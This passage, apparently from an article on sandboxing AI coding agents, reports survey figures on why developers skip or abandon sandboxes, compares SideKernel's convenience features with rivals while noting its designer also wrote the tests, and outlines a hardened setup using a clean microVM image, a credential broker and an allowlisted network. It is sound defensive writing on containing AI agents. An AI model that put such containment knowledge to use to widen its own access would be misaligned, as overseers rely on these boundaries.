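Among the people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Better defaults might therefore get more of them to use a sandbox than better features would. Six of the seven people who had tried a sandbox and stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

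Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network ports and local connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, seven found sharing files hard or slow, and four complained about speed. Nine of the current users had no significant difficulties.

These complaints are awkward for a sandbox's designer, because the obvious remedies are shared folders, forwarded ports and shared logins. Prasakis tested SideKernel and four competitors for 23 convenience features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. The list includes forwarding ports without a restart and copying text from the sandbox to the host, so the score measures convenience rather than safety. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, and nobody has yet done a formal security review of SideKernel.

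A company can make some of the setup easier without weakening the boundary by preparing a clean image with its usual tools installed and no credentials. On the example laptop, the developer could start a microVM from that image in clone mode, turn off SSH forwarding, and allow connections only to the model provider and the package registry. A broker would supply the model's key, and the test would use a disposable database inside the microVM. The developer would then only need to review the finished fix and upload it.
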